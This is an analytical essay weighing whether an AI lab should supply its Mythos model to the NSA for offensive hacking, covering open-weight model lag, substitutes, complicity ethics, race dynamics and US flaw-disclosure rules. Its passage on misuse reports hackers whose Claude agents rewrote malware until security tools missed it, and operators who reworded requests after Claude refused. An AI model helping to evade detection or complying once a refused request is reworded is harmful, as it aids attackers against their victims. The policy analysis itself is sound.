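Critics suspect commercial motives. The Decoder reports that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which helps US immigration authorities track migrants. We can't infer Anthropic's motive from its supplying the NSA, because a company might do that either for money or out of a belief in democratic leadership. Its refusal in February is better evidence of motive, because it put revenue at risk.

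The claim that defence requires offence looks more like a later addition. Anthropic presented Mythos as a defensive tool in April. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the NSA first used the model on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for vulnerabilities before exploring offensive use. The anonymous source's explanation appeared in June, in the same report that disclosed the offensive work. But Anthropic had already accepted hacking by January, when its policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and Amodei wrote about disrupting autocracies from within.

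The Windows on Theory post expresses the hope that a careful supplier can shape how its technology is used, but does so openly in hindsight. Its author wishes the deal had come about under different circumstances and asks whether the company can "make lemonade out of this lemon". The post tells us little about why OpenAI's leaders signed. Baker's remark about access can't establish their motive either, because it dates from about two months after the deal.

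A reason that a lab thought of only after agreeing to supply can still be a good one. If OpenAI's safeguards prevent abuses that another supplier would have allowed, the contract did some good, whatever the executives were thinking when they signed it. An assessor predicting what a lab will do next should give most weight to the reasons it acted on before it came under scrutiny. Judging whether the supply is justified requires testing the premises of all the lab's reasons, including any it thought of afterwards.

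## Testing the claim that withholding cedes the capability to adversaries

According to *АНБ застосовує нову ШІ-модель Mythos проти Ірану та Китаю*, from the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, a source told the Financial Times that if nobody used Mythos to create attack agents, adversaries would find a way to do it themselves.

The argument combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Adversaries will get the capability whatever the lab does.
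2. If one lab refuses, its own government will have to do without.
3. If every lab in the country refuses, the government will have to do without.

An estimate of China's lag is relevant mainly to the first claim. How much a lab's refusal would harm the American government depends on who else could supply the capability.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so adversaries can get at least the capability these models offer. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated how far the best open-weight models lag behind the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed models, which customers can use only through the developer.

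AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as taking apart a program to find its flaws, and it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that GLM-5.2 lagged closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

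A few months is a large gap in this field. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model 4 months behind can complete tasks about 55 percent as long as the leading models can, and a model 7 months behind about 36 percent as long.

AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the lag held, they would match it between August and November. The best evidence so far comes from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models at offensive tasks and couldn't complete the hardest stages of exploit development. The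 test doesn't settle how long the lag is, because when the leading models improve so fast, a model can score far below them and still be only a short time behind.

The estimate has other limits. A state may have better models than those it lets its companies publish. But AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and the model started with access to the network. Nick Polk, a White House cybersecurity official quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Officials*, pointed out in May that real attackers have to get in first, so a high score in the simulation doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded ministry.

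Once an adversary has an open-weight model, the developer can't withdraw it or monitor its use. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model AISI tested in July, occasionally refused a task but complied when asked again. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and attacks without resistance. Price is hardly an obstacle either. A long run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

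Other estimates are similar. American experts cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, put China perhaps six months or less behind in advanced models generally. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* earlier estimated the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data. These estimates may rely on some of the same benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

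Adversaries will therefore probably get the capability anyway, with a delay of months rather than years, but American labs influence the length of that delay. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of training their models on Claude's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* names DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, among them. The estimates by Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra imply that such copying has at least halved the American lead. A Chinese company can copy millions of answers from a public product but few from a model on a closed government network. A lab that worries about ceding capability to China should therefore look first at how it protects its commercial products.

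### Adversaries that already use American models

Some adversaries use a lab's own model rather than waiting for a copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which hackers used Claude.

One group, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The group also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system.

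Another group ran what Anthropic calls an exploit foundry. Its operators spoke Chinese, were probably based in Changsha, and included two undergraduates. They used Claude to take apart the software of network devices, guess where the flaws might be, write exploits and test them on copies in a lab. One of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Both cases support the claim that adversaries can already do serious damage, but the hackers used Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operation that used Mythos or Fable, its more capable model families, although someone tried to copy one of those models illicitly. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, partly to reach an unreleased Claude model. He tried more than a dozen routes to it and failed each time. Restricting a model can therefore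 keep it from some determined attackers, at least for a while.

Hackers often find it easier to steal from a lab's customers than from the lab itself. Some stole access keys from Anthropic's customers and ran Claude at the customers' expense, and one hacktivist campaign used stolen keys for a month. Vetting customers helps only as long as every approved customer protects its keys, so each new customer adds a way for the capability to leak. Wide commercial access increases this risk much more than supplying one spy agency does.

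A refusal doesn't always end a harmful project. The operators of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia reworded their requests when Claude refused and kept building. In the Central African Republic, Claude refused to help a Russian propagandist name real people as militants, so he attributed the claims to anonymous sources. Hackers can also take a rejected request to another model, such as Kimi K3.

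Anthropic's report is good evidence that hostile states and criminals use Claude. It doesn't show how much Anthropic's refusals slow them down overall, because Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can't see what the same people do with other companies' models. The report is also of little use in judging whether to supply the NSA, because refusing an American agency would not close any hacker's account.

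### Whether the NSA would have to do without

To find out what a government would lose if one lab refused to supply it, an assessor has to compare that lab's model with the best available alternative. Goldstein noted that in April 2026 OpenAI was reportedly about six months behind Anthropic in building a comparable model. AISI's tests suggest a much smaller gap. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

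Mythos was probably better, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. If the two models were equally good at The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than a third of the time. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as Mythos in the company's own test, though the conditions may have differed from AISI's. Anthropic's advantage in this kind of work seems to have lasted months at most.

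A good model is a substitute only if the agency can get it. OpenAI says it isn't working for the NSA for now, so the agency would first need a new agreement. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI quickly in February, so this need not take long. Officials told The New York Times that by mid-August the military had replaced Claude in nearly all the systems that had used it. One official said the Pentagon had recently added a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But these replacements are mostly for work other than hacking, and Pentagon officials have an interest in saying they can manage without a company they have banned.

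Officials seem to have found Mythos hard to replace. The NSA kept using the model experimentally despite the ban, and senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder without it. A former official said that "panic set in" when Anthropic announced Mythos just after the Pentagon had cut itself off. Agencies rarely go to such trouble for a product they can easily buy elsewhere. However, they had fewer alternatives in April than they do now.

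In June the administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models for about two weeks, which served as a rough test of withholding. Some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, according to anonymous sources in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). One source thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions. An official cited there said that the NSA's testers lost access because their permission came through Project Glasswing. If the NSA disclosed which model those analysts switched to and how much worse their results were, we could directly measure how replaceable Mythos is.

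The NSA is meanwhile reducing its dependence on any one company. Its deputy director said in August that it wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency also has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing new models, though the deputy director didn't say which companies take part.

My estimate for late 2026 would be a delay of a few weeks to a few months if Anthropic alone refused.

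Most of that would go on contracts, security approval and learning to use a different model. So the claim that one lab's refusal would leave the government without the capability is mostly false, though it was closer to true in April.

### If every American lab refused

The government would lose much more from a joint refusal. It could still download and adapt an open-weight model, but it would be using the same models as its adversaries, which are 4 to 7 months behind the best. According to MeriTalk, Paul Lyons, a Pentagon cyber official, said in May that the United States holds a strategic advantage because American companies lead the field. If those companies all refused, the government would lose most of that advantage.

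If only one lab refused, the agency could close the gap with a single switch to a competitor's model, but if all of them refused, the loss would also recur each time the labs improved their models. The agency would still have its human hackers and existing tools, and it could train its own models, though probably slowly and at great expense. The government could also try to force the labs to cooperate, as Hegseth threatened to do in February under the Defense Production Act.

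The claim about a joint refusal by American labs is thus the more plausible of the two about the government's own access, but no lab currently faces that choice. OpenAI, Google and others have accepted the Pentagon's terms for "lawful operational use", and nothing public suggests that they plan to refuse hacking work together. The claim is therefore irrelevant when an Anthropic executive uses it to defend a contract, though it does matter to a legislator considering an industry-wide ban.

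### "Unilateral disarmament"

A recently departed senior official, speaking anonymously, told The New York Times that shutting down the use of Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament". The phrase appeared in a passage about tests of whether Mythos could break into foreign networks. In September Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, used the same words on the record, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. But he was rejecting calls to slow AI development, so his remark isn't a second source for the claim about Mythos.

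Both words of the phrase are open to question. "Disarmament" suggests that the United States would give up its weapons, but without Mythos the NSA would still have its staff, its existing exploits and access to other models. The description would fit better if all labs refused together, though it would still be an exaggeration.

Giving up offensive cyber capability also differs from giving up nuclear weapons, although the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, has likened AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons". A country that stops breaking into foreign networks can still repair its own, whereas a country without nuclear weapons can't threaten to retaliate with them. If the United States gave up Mythos altogether, the most immediate danger would be the unrepaired flaws in its military systems. A lab could therefore refuse to help with foreign intrusions and still help with repairs, if it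 could separate the two in practice.

Calling restraint "unilateral" assumes that rivals would not limit themselves in return. That's a fair assumption about public commitments at present, and Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, sees little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. Yet some Chinese officials have privately discussed some form of arms control, according to The New York Times. Evan Medeiros, a former National Security Council official, told the newspaper that China seems more interested in talks about AI than about nuclear arms or missile defence, because it sees a gap that may favour the United States.

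The official could reply that even a short interruption matters in espionage. A six-month lead may be enough to enter a foreign network and install a hidden way back in that might last for years. During a delay, the ministry may repair the flaw before the NSA can use it. This is the best argument for treating a brief delay as a serious loss, but it requires evidence that Mythos gets into networks the NSA couldn't otherwise enter, and the public record describes only tests of that ability.

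### Replaceability in numbers

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would supply the same thing if this lab refused. A simple formula shows how it affects the decision:

Net effect = m(b − h) − s

Here m is the number of months until a substitute arrives, b is the monthly benefit of the agency having the model, and h is the monthly harm from its use. The last term, s, is the harm from supplying that occurs whether or not a substitute arrives. For example, a foreign government might expand its own hacking programme when it learns of the contract, and keep it going even if a competitor later takes over the work. If supplying prevents more such harm than it causes, s is negative.

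All the numbers in the table are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Case | m | b | h | s | Net effect of supplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute arrives soon | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| Substitute arrives late | 6 | 10 | 4 | 8 | +28 |
| Substitute arrives soon, lab improves controls | 1 | 10 | 4 | −5 | +11 |
| Harmful use, substitute arrives soon | 1 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −6 |
| Harmful use, substitute arrives late | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 | −36 |

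In the first row, supplying brings 6 points of benefit in the month before a substitute arrives but does 8 points of harm that no substitute would undo, so the lab does better to refuse. If the substitute takes six months, the benefit grows to 36 points and outweighs the harm. The break-even point is 8/6 months, or about 40 days. In the third row, the lab's presence improves the agency's controls, perhaps because the lab's engineers notice misuse that a less careful supplier would miss, so supplying is worthwhile even for a month.

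In the last two rows, by contrast, the agency's use does more harm than good. A refusal prevents 36 points of harm if the substitute is six months away, but only 6 if it is one month away.

Replaceability therefore weakens the case for supplying as well as the case for refusing. A lab can't consistently claim both that its refusal would change nothing, because a competitor would step in, and that its country would be defenceless without it. If a competitor can step in next month, most of the benefit would arrive anyway, and the decision depends mainly on s. The evidence on Mythos suggests that Anthropic is now close to this position. An assessor should ask less about China's progress and more about how other states react to the contract and whether the lab's presence improves the controls.

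The formula treats each month as equally valuable, although an agency may gain most from a new model in its first weeks. It also covers only one model, whereas a lab that refuses every new model imposes a delay each time. The size of h depends on whose harm counts. If the NSA uses the Ferry flaw to read a foreign ministry's files, the ministry's staff would count a great deal of harm that an American official may not count at all.

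Finally, the lab's choice can change m. If Anthropic refused publicly, OpenAI's employees might press their company to refuse too, and the substitute would take longer to arrive. Or OpenAI might hurry to win the contract. Which of these happened would affect the result more than a small error in estimating b.

### Whether it matters who does the harm

Some philosophers deny that a decision like this depends only on its net effect. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist who badly needs a job to support his family. A colleague offers him one in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their overall consequences, would tell George to accept.

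Williams objects that George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments around which he has built his life, and he can't set it aside whenever other people's plans make that the efficient choice. On this view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, beyond our responsibility for what others do if we don't act.

Critics answer that George may be putting his conscience ahead of other people's safety, since his integrity does nothing for the victims if his refusal leads to deadlier weapons. It's also unclear whether a company can have integrity in Williams's sense. Williams's argument applies more directly to an engineer whom Anthropic asks to work inside the NSA, since that person may have joined the company to make AI safer.

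Anthropic also has more reason to refuse than George does. George slows the work by taking the job, because his replacement would do it faster. If Anthropic has the most capable model, its acceptance speeds up the agency's hacking, so the argument that a reluctant supplier reduces harm depends entirely on better controls.

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in the title of his paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each leaves one villager hungry. If each takes one bean from every bowl, no bandit makes a difference any villager would notice, but the whole village still goes hungry. Glover concludes that we should hold each bandit responsible for a share of the total harm, however small the effect on any one person.

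The same reasoning is tempting for AI labs. If five labs could supply an agency, each can say that its own refusal would make no difference, and all five may supply it. The analogy is imperfect, because the bandits need one another to empty the bowls, whereas one lab can supply the whole capability. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, and this principle fits the labs better. A defender of supply can reply that the principle supports an agreement among the labs, and that until one exists, a single refusal may only hand the contract to a less careful company.

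Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), separate two questions that this exchange treats as one: whether someone contributed to another person's wrong, and whether contributing was nevertheless the best choice. Someone who lends a burglar a ladder is complicit even if a neighbour would have lent one too. In their account, it's enough that the contribution could have been essential to the crime. How blameworthy the helper is depends on how bad the wrong was, how much the help contributed, what the helper knew, and whether the helper shared the burglar's purpose.

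If another supplier would step in, that can help to justify a lab's choice to supply offensive cyber capability, but it doesn't clear the lab of complicity. Aid workers face this problem when they feed refugees in camps that armed groups control, because some of the food sustains fighters who have committed atrocities. They may be right to stay, but they still contribute to something bad and should try to limit it. A lab in the same position should at least admit what it contributes and press for safeguards.

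Complicity also requires that the agency is doing something wrong. If reading a hostile ministry's files is legitimate espionage, a lab is not to blame for helping, even if it provides the decisive exploit. If the agency shuts down a hospital, the lab's blame depends heavily on what it knew and how closely it was involved. A lab that sold a general model without knowing the target bears less blame than one whose engineer repaired the exploit.

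### How rival states respond

The formula's last term includes the reactions of other states. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the severity of a security dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. When attack is easier and the two kinds of preparation look alike, each state has to fear the other's preparations and has a reason to strike or arm early.

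Offensive AI seems close to this worst case. Flaws are found faster than they are fixed, and China can't verify that an NSA model searching Chinese networks is only gathering intelligence. American officials also speak openly of superiority. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Biden administration official quoted in NonZero Newsletter, wants America's offensive cyber operators to "maintain and extend a competitive advantage". Chinese planners who read such statements will probably ask for more funding.

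Jervis's argument applies to states that mainly seek security. Restraint won't reassure a rival that intends to attack anyway, and may encourage it. American officials can point to Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, two Chinese campaigns that got into American power grids, water systems and communications networks before Mythos existed. An assessor needs to know whether supplying Mythos made China do more than it would have done otherwise, and no public evidence shows this either way. Medeiros's remarks suggest that American capability might even make China readier to negotiate.

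A race between developers can be dangerous even if nobody attacks. Ferguson describes two barely controlled races in AI, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of such a race in "Racing to the Precipice" (2013). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winning team's AI causes no disaster equals that team's safety level.

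The teams also differ in how much they mind losing to a rival, which is measured by their enmity, e. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so at e = 1 it would find a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s (here a level of caution, not the harm in the earlier formula), the other team can win by lowering its own safety to just under s − d. It will want to do so if winning this way gives it more than losing would, which is true when s − d > s(1 − e), or equivalently when s > d/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1, without provoking the other team to overtake it.

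In a hypothetical case with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If the lead also rose to 0.4, the chance of disaster would still be 60 percent.

Both sides can use this result. Amodei's case for a democratic lead corresponds to increasing d, which gives the leader room to be careful. His critics can answer that arming spy agencies increases e. Supplying the NSA doesn't obviously increase d, because hacking foreign networks doesn't in itself help Anthropic train its next model. The contract might increase d indirectly, through revenue or government support, but a defender of the contract would have to show that this effect outweighs any extra hostility.

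Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger in their model increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. By that logic, publishing an estimate that China lags by 4 to 7 months could make the race more dangerous. AISI measures the lag because defenders need to know how long they have to prepare, a benefit that the model leaves out.

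The race model's main weakness here is that it assumes a single winner and a finishing line. That may suit a race to build an AI far more capable than people, but in espionage several states can break into one another's networks for decades. Jervis's two conditions are a better guide to hacking. The race model is relevant to the NSA contract only to the extent that hostility over hacking makes governments and labs less careful when they develop the next generation of models.

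## Testing the claim that building attacks improves defence

A lab could justify its contract with the NSA, even if a competitor would supply the agency next month, by showing that the agency's attack work makes other people's computers safer. An anonymous source made roughly this claim to the Financial Times, saying that effective defence requires effective offence. Whether it is true depends on whether whoever finds a flaw and writes an exploit for it then tells the software's maker or keeps the flaw secret to use it.

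### When writing an exploit helps a defender

Software makers receive many reports of flaws, and a working exploit moves a serious one to the top of the list. Shao (2026) adds in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that researchers may break into a server to see what an attacker could do with a flaw.

Building exploits also shows which repairs can wait. In an early test on the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that Claude was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. Claude's few working exploits succeeded only in a test version without the sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. The sandbox in ordinary Firefox would have stopped them, so a defender could have made other repairs first. But these priorities go out of date quickly. Anthropic later reported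 that Mythos Preview had combined four flaws into a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox.

A test on an organisation's own network shows whether the alarms go off and how far an intruder gets before anyone notices. The NSA's tests on classified American systems were of this kind.

None of this work requires breaking into anyone else's computers, but intrusion sometimes protects people. In 2014 the Dutch intelligence service AIVD got into the network of Cozy Bear, a Russian state hacking group. Huib Modderkolk reported in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* in 2018 that the Dutch watched the group at work and warned the Americans about its attack on the State Department. Practising attacks on a private copy of a program could not have produced that warning. However, the AIVD's target was a group of hackers, whereas an agency that reads a foreign ministry's mail may learn a lot about diplomacy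 without making any server safer.

### From a found flaw to a repaired computer

The best public evidence that attack skill helps defenders comes from programmes whose members report what they find. Repairing a flaw takes four stages: a person or model finds what looks like a flaw, a person confirms that it is real, the maker publishes a patch, and the people who run the software install it. Labs mostly publish figures for the first stage, but an intruder can still use the Ferry flaw against a hospital until the hospital installs the patch.

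The largest numbers come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that Mythos found more than 10,000 critical flaws through the programme in a single month. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* reports that more than 1,500 had been confirmed and almost 100 patched, and that Anthropic expected the confirmed total to reach as many as 3,900.

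*The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a security vendor's commentary published by Federal News Network, claims that fewer than 1 percent of the flaws Mythos discovered had been fully patched. That sounds much worse than Risky Bulletin's figures, but the two sources may be using different denominators. A hundred patches are 7 percent of 1,500 confirmed flaws but 1 percent of 10,000 discovered ones, so a patch rate can't be interpreted without knowing which total it uses.

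The share is also low because makers need weeks to write and test a repair. Disclosures rose later. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.) The timing is consistent with Glasswing contributing to the increase, but people were also using other models to find flaws by then.

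OpenAI makes similar claims for GPT-6 Cyber. According to Shao, the company says researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. That is more than five times as many exploits as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Linux exploits give someone with an ordinary account on a machine complete control of it, so an outsider would first need another way in.

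These figures are impressive as a measure of skill, but incomplete as a measure of defence. They count discoveries and exploits, and a defender also needs to know how many flaws the Firefox and Linux developers have repaired. If patches exist for the 360 Linux flaws that people already knew about, the new exploits threaten precisely the servers whose owners have not installed the patches.

European agencies have smaller numbers, but theirs include whether maintainers confirmed the flaws. OpenAI describes a November 2026 review in which ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' own networks, used several frontier models to look for flaws in 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of those, or about 84. That answers the common complaint that most AI-written reports waste maintainers' time. The figure does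 not measure how many serious flaws the models missed or how many reports nobody assessed. It also covers all the models tested, so it cannot be used to work out how much OpenAI's models contributed.

In separate work, ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers have published fixes for all four. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, found six flaws in MikroTik's router operating system. Its researchers tested the findings on real devices and reported them to the company, which released fixes. Six flaws are far fewer than 10,000, but here a named agency has confirmed that the fixes stop attacks it had already observed.

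| Programme | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, in Techzine and Risky Bulletin | Over 10,000 critical flaws in one month | Over 1,500 | Almost 100 | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Cyber, in Shao | 81 in Firefox, 588 in Linux | OpenAI's own account | Unknown | Unknown |
| ENISA and CERT-EU review, in OpenAI | 88 assessed | About 84 | Unknown | Unknown |
| ENISA's own use, in OpenAI | 4 | 4 | 4 | Unknown |
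| CERT Polska, in OpenAI | 6 | 6 | 6 | Unknown |

The last column has no numbers because hardly anyone collects them. The few surveys that exist are discouraging. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) cites an ENISA assessment in which 45 percent of the surveyed companies that manage other organisations' IT took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Attackers can turn a newly published flaw into a working attack within days. If one such company runs Ferry for 20 hospitals, its delay exposes all of them.

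Faster discovery can therefore make a hospital that is slow to install patches less safe for a while, because every patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Some providers may have to let software install patches without waiting for a manager's approval, but a bad patch can shut down the system it was meant to protect. OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. In June it announced that it wanted to move beyond discovery and automate the whole patching process, and said its models had already generated patches for browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel (*Daybreak*, 2026). A maintainer still has to accept a model-generated patch, and an administrator has to install it.

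### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

Everything in the table came from people who meant to report what they found. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw secret, and in the United States that decision goes through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), where "equities" means the interests at stake.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts how the government set up a process in 2010 for deciding whether to disclose software flaws, and kept its existence secret until 2014. That year researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption that many websites use. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support its denial, revealed that a formal process existed and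 leaned towards disclosure. The office did not mention that the agencies had not followed the process for its first three years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, later said that only the NSA had been reviewing the flaws it knew about, and that it did so internally.

Suppose an NSA analyst finds the Ferry flaw. Under the deadlines in the 2010 charter, as Zero Day describes them, the case goes like this:

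1. The NSA describes the flaw to the process's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. Within one business day the secretariat notifies the other agencies. They have five days to say how either choice would affect them. Homeland Security might answer that American hospitals run Ferry, and the CIA that the foreign ministry does.
3. A review board tries to agree and otherwise votes. Its members include the CIA, the NSA, Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State.
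4. If the board decides to disclose, the NSA has seven business days to tell Ferry's maker.
5. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it looks at the case again a year later. Should the government learn sooner that criminals or another state are using the flaw, members have one business day to reconsider.

The board also has choices in between. It can warn only selected organisations, limit how the agencies use the flaw, or let the maker know by "indirect means", a term the charter does not define.

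The White House published a revised charter in November 2017. According to Security Today's *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency* (2017), the board weighs defence, intelligence and police operations, commerce, and relations with international partners. Rapid7 (2017) adds that the board also considers how likely the maker is to write a patch and operators are to install it. Under that last criterion, if hospitals are known to update slowly, the board has a reason to keep a flaw secret, because disclosure would protect fewer hospitals and alert more attackers.

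The risk is also hard to estimate. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to work out how many medical devices and banking machines contain a given piece of its code. If Ferry's maker licensed the upload routine to three other companies, the board might never find out.

The 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. But Congress has written only the reporting duties into law, so an administration can reverse this preference if it tells the intelligence committees. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day he could easily imagine the second Trump administration doing so.

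### Exceptions and published figures

Some flaws never reach the board for a decision. An agency that buys a flaw under a non-disclosure agreement, or gets it from a foreign government on similar terms, may be barred from telling the maker. Edward Snowden, quoted by TechTarget, called this an "enormous loophole permitting digital arms brokers" to keep critical American flaws from disclosure. Rapid7 points to a further exception for "sensitive operations", which the charter does not define. Agencies must still report excluded flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there were.

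The published figures fit on one page. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, of which 29 were new and 10 had been kept secret by the board in earlier years. The law also requires a count of the disclosed flaws known to have been patched, but ODNI says this number "is unknown" because the intelligence agencies don't collect it.

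The page also omits the number of flaws the board kept. The government used to claim that it disclosed more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviewed. If that was true of the new flaws in 2023, the board kept at most three of about 32. But it must also have been holding at least ten from earlier years, and neither figure includes the flaws that the exceptions removed. The U.S. Code requires ODNI to give the congressional intelligence committees a fuller, classified count each year, including exclusions by category. Senator Ron Wyden's office told Zero Day that even this doesn't allow proper oversight. An aide complained that the public can't tell how often the agencies that attack outvote those that defend.

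### Flaws that an agency finds with a lab's model

The process covers flaws that the government or its contractors discover, and the published rules make no exception for those found with AI. If an NSA analyst finds the Ferry flaw with Mythos, it should go to the board like any other. There is no public information on whether this happens. A member of the congressional intelligence committees would know whom to ask, because the law required the Director of National Intelligence to tell those committees which official in each intelligence agency decides what to submit. Each agency must also report any significant change to its own process or criteria within 30 days.

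Contracts could exclude such flaws from the process. The charter recognises non-disclosure agreements "or other agreements" with private companies that limit what the government may disclose. A careless confidentiality clause about a model's output might limit disclosure in the same way, even though the government would be subscribing to a model rather than buying a flaw. Anthropic could settle this without revealing secrets by stating that its contract places no restriction on telling software makers about flaws in their products.

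The lab will usually not learn what the agency found. If the analyst works on a classified network, the result stays there. An Anthropic engineer inside the NSA might see the Ferry flaw on a colleague's screen, but a security clearance ordinarily forbids passing it on, even to Anthropic's disclosure team. Techzine reports that Glasswing's rules let participants share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and others, which allows the NSA to report a flaw but doesn't require it to.

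Anthropic can still run its own copy of Mythos on Ferry, find the same missing check and report it to the maker. This requires no clearance and reveals nothing about the NSA's work. The agency would lose its access to the ministry if the maker fixed the flaw, so it has a reason to ask the lab not to scan Ferry. An assessor should ask whether the contract, or any informal understanding, limits which software the lab scans or when it reports flaws. A lab that keeps this freedom offsets some of the harm of supplying the agency.

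The number of flaws is a problem too. At its 2023 pace, the government would take more than 38 years to disclose 1,500 flaws, though that pace partly reflects how few flaws came before the board. A board that gives each case five days of consultation cannot handle thousands. *After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the process must change because of the coming AI-driven surge in flaws.

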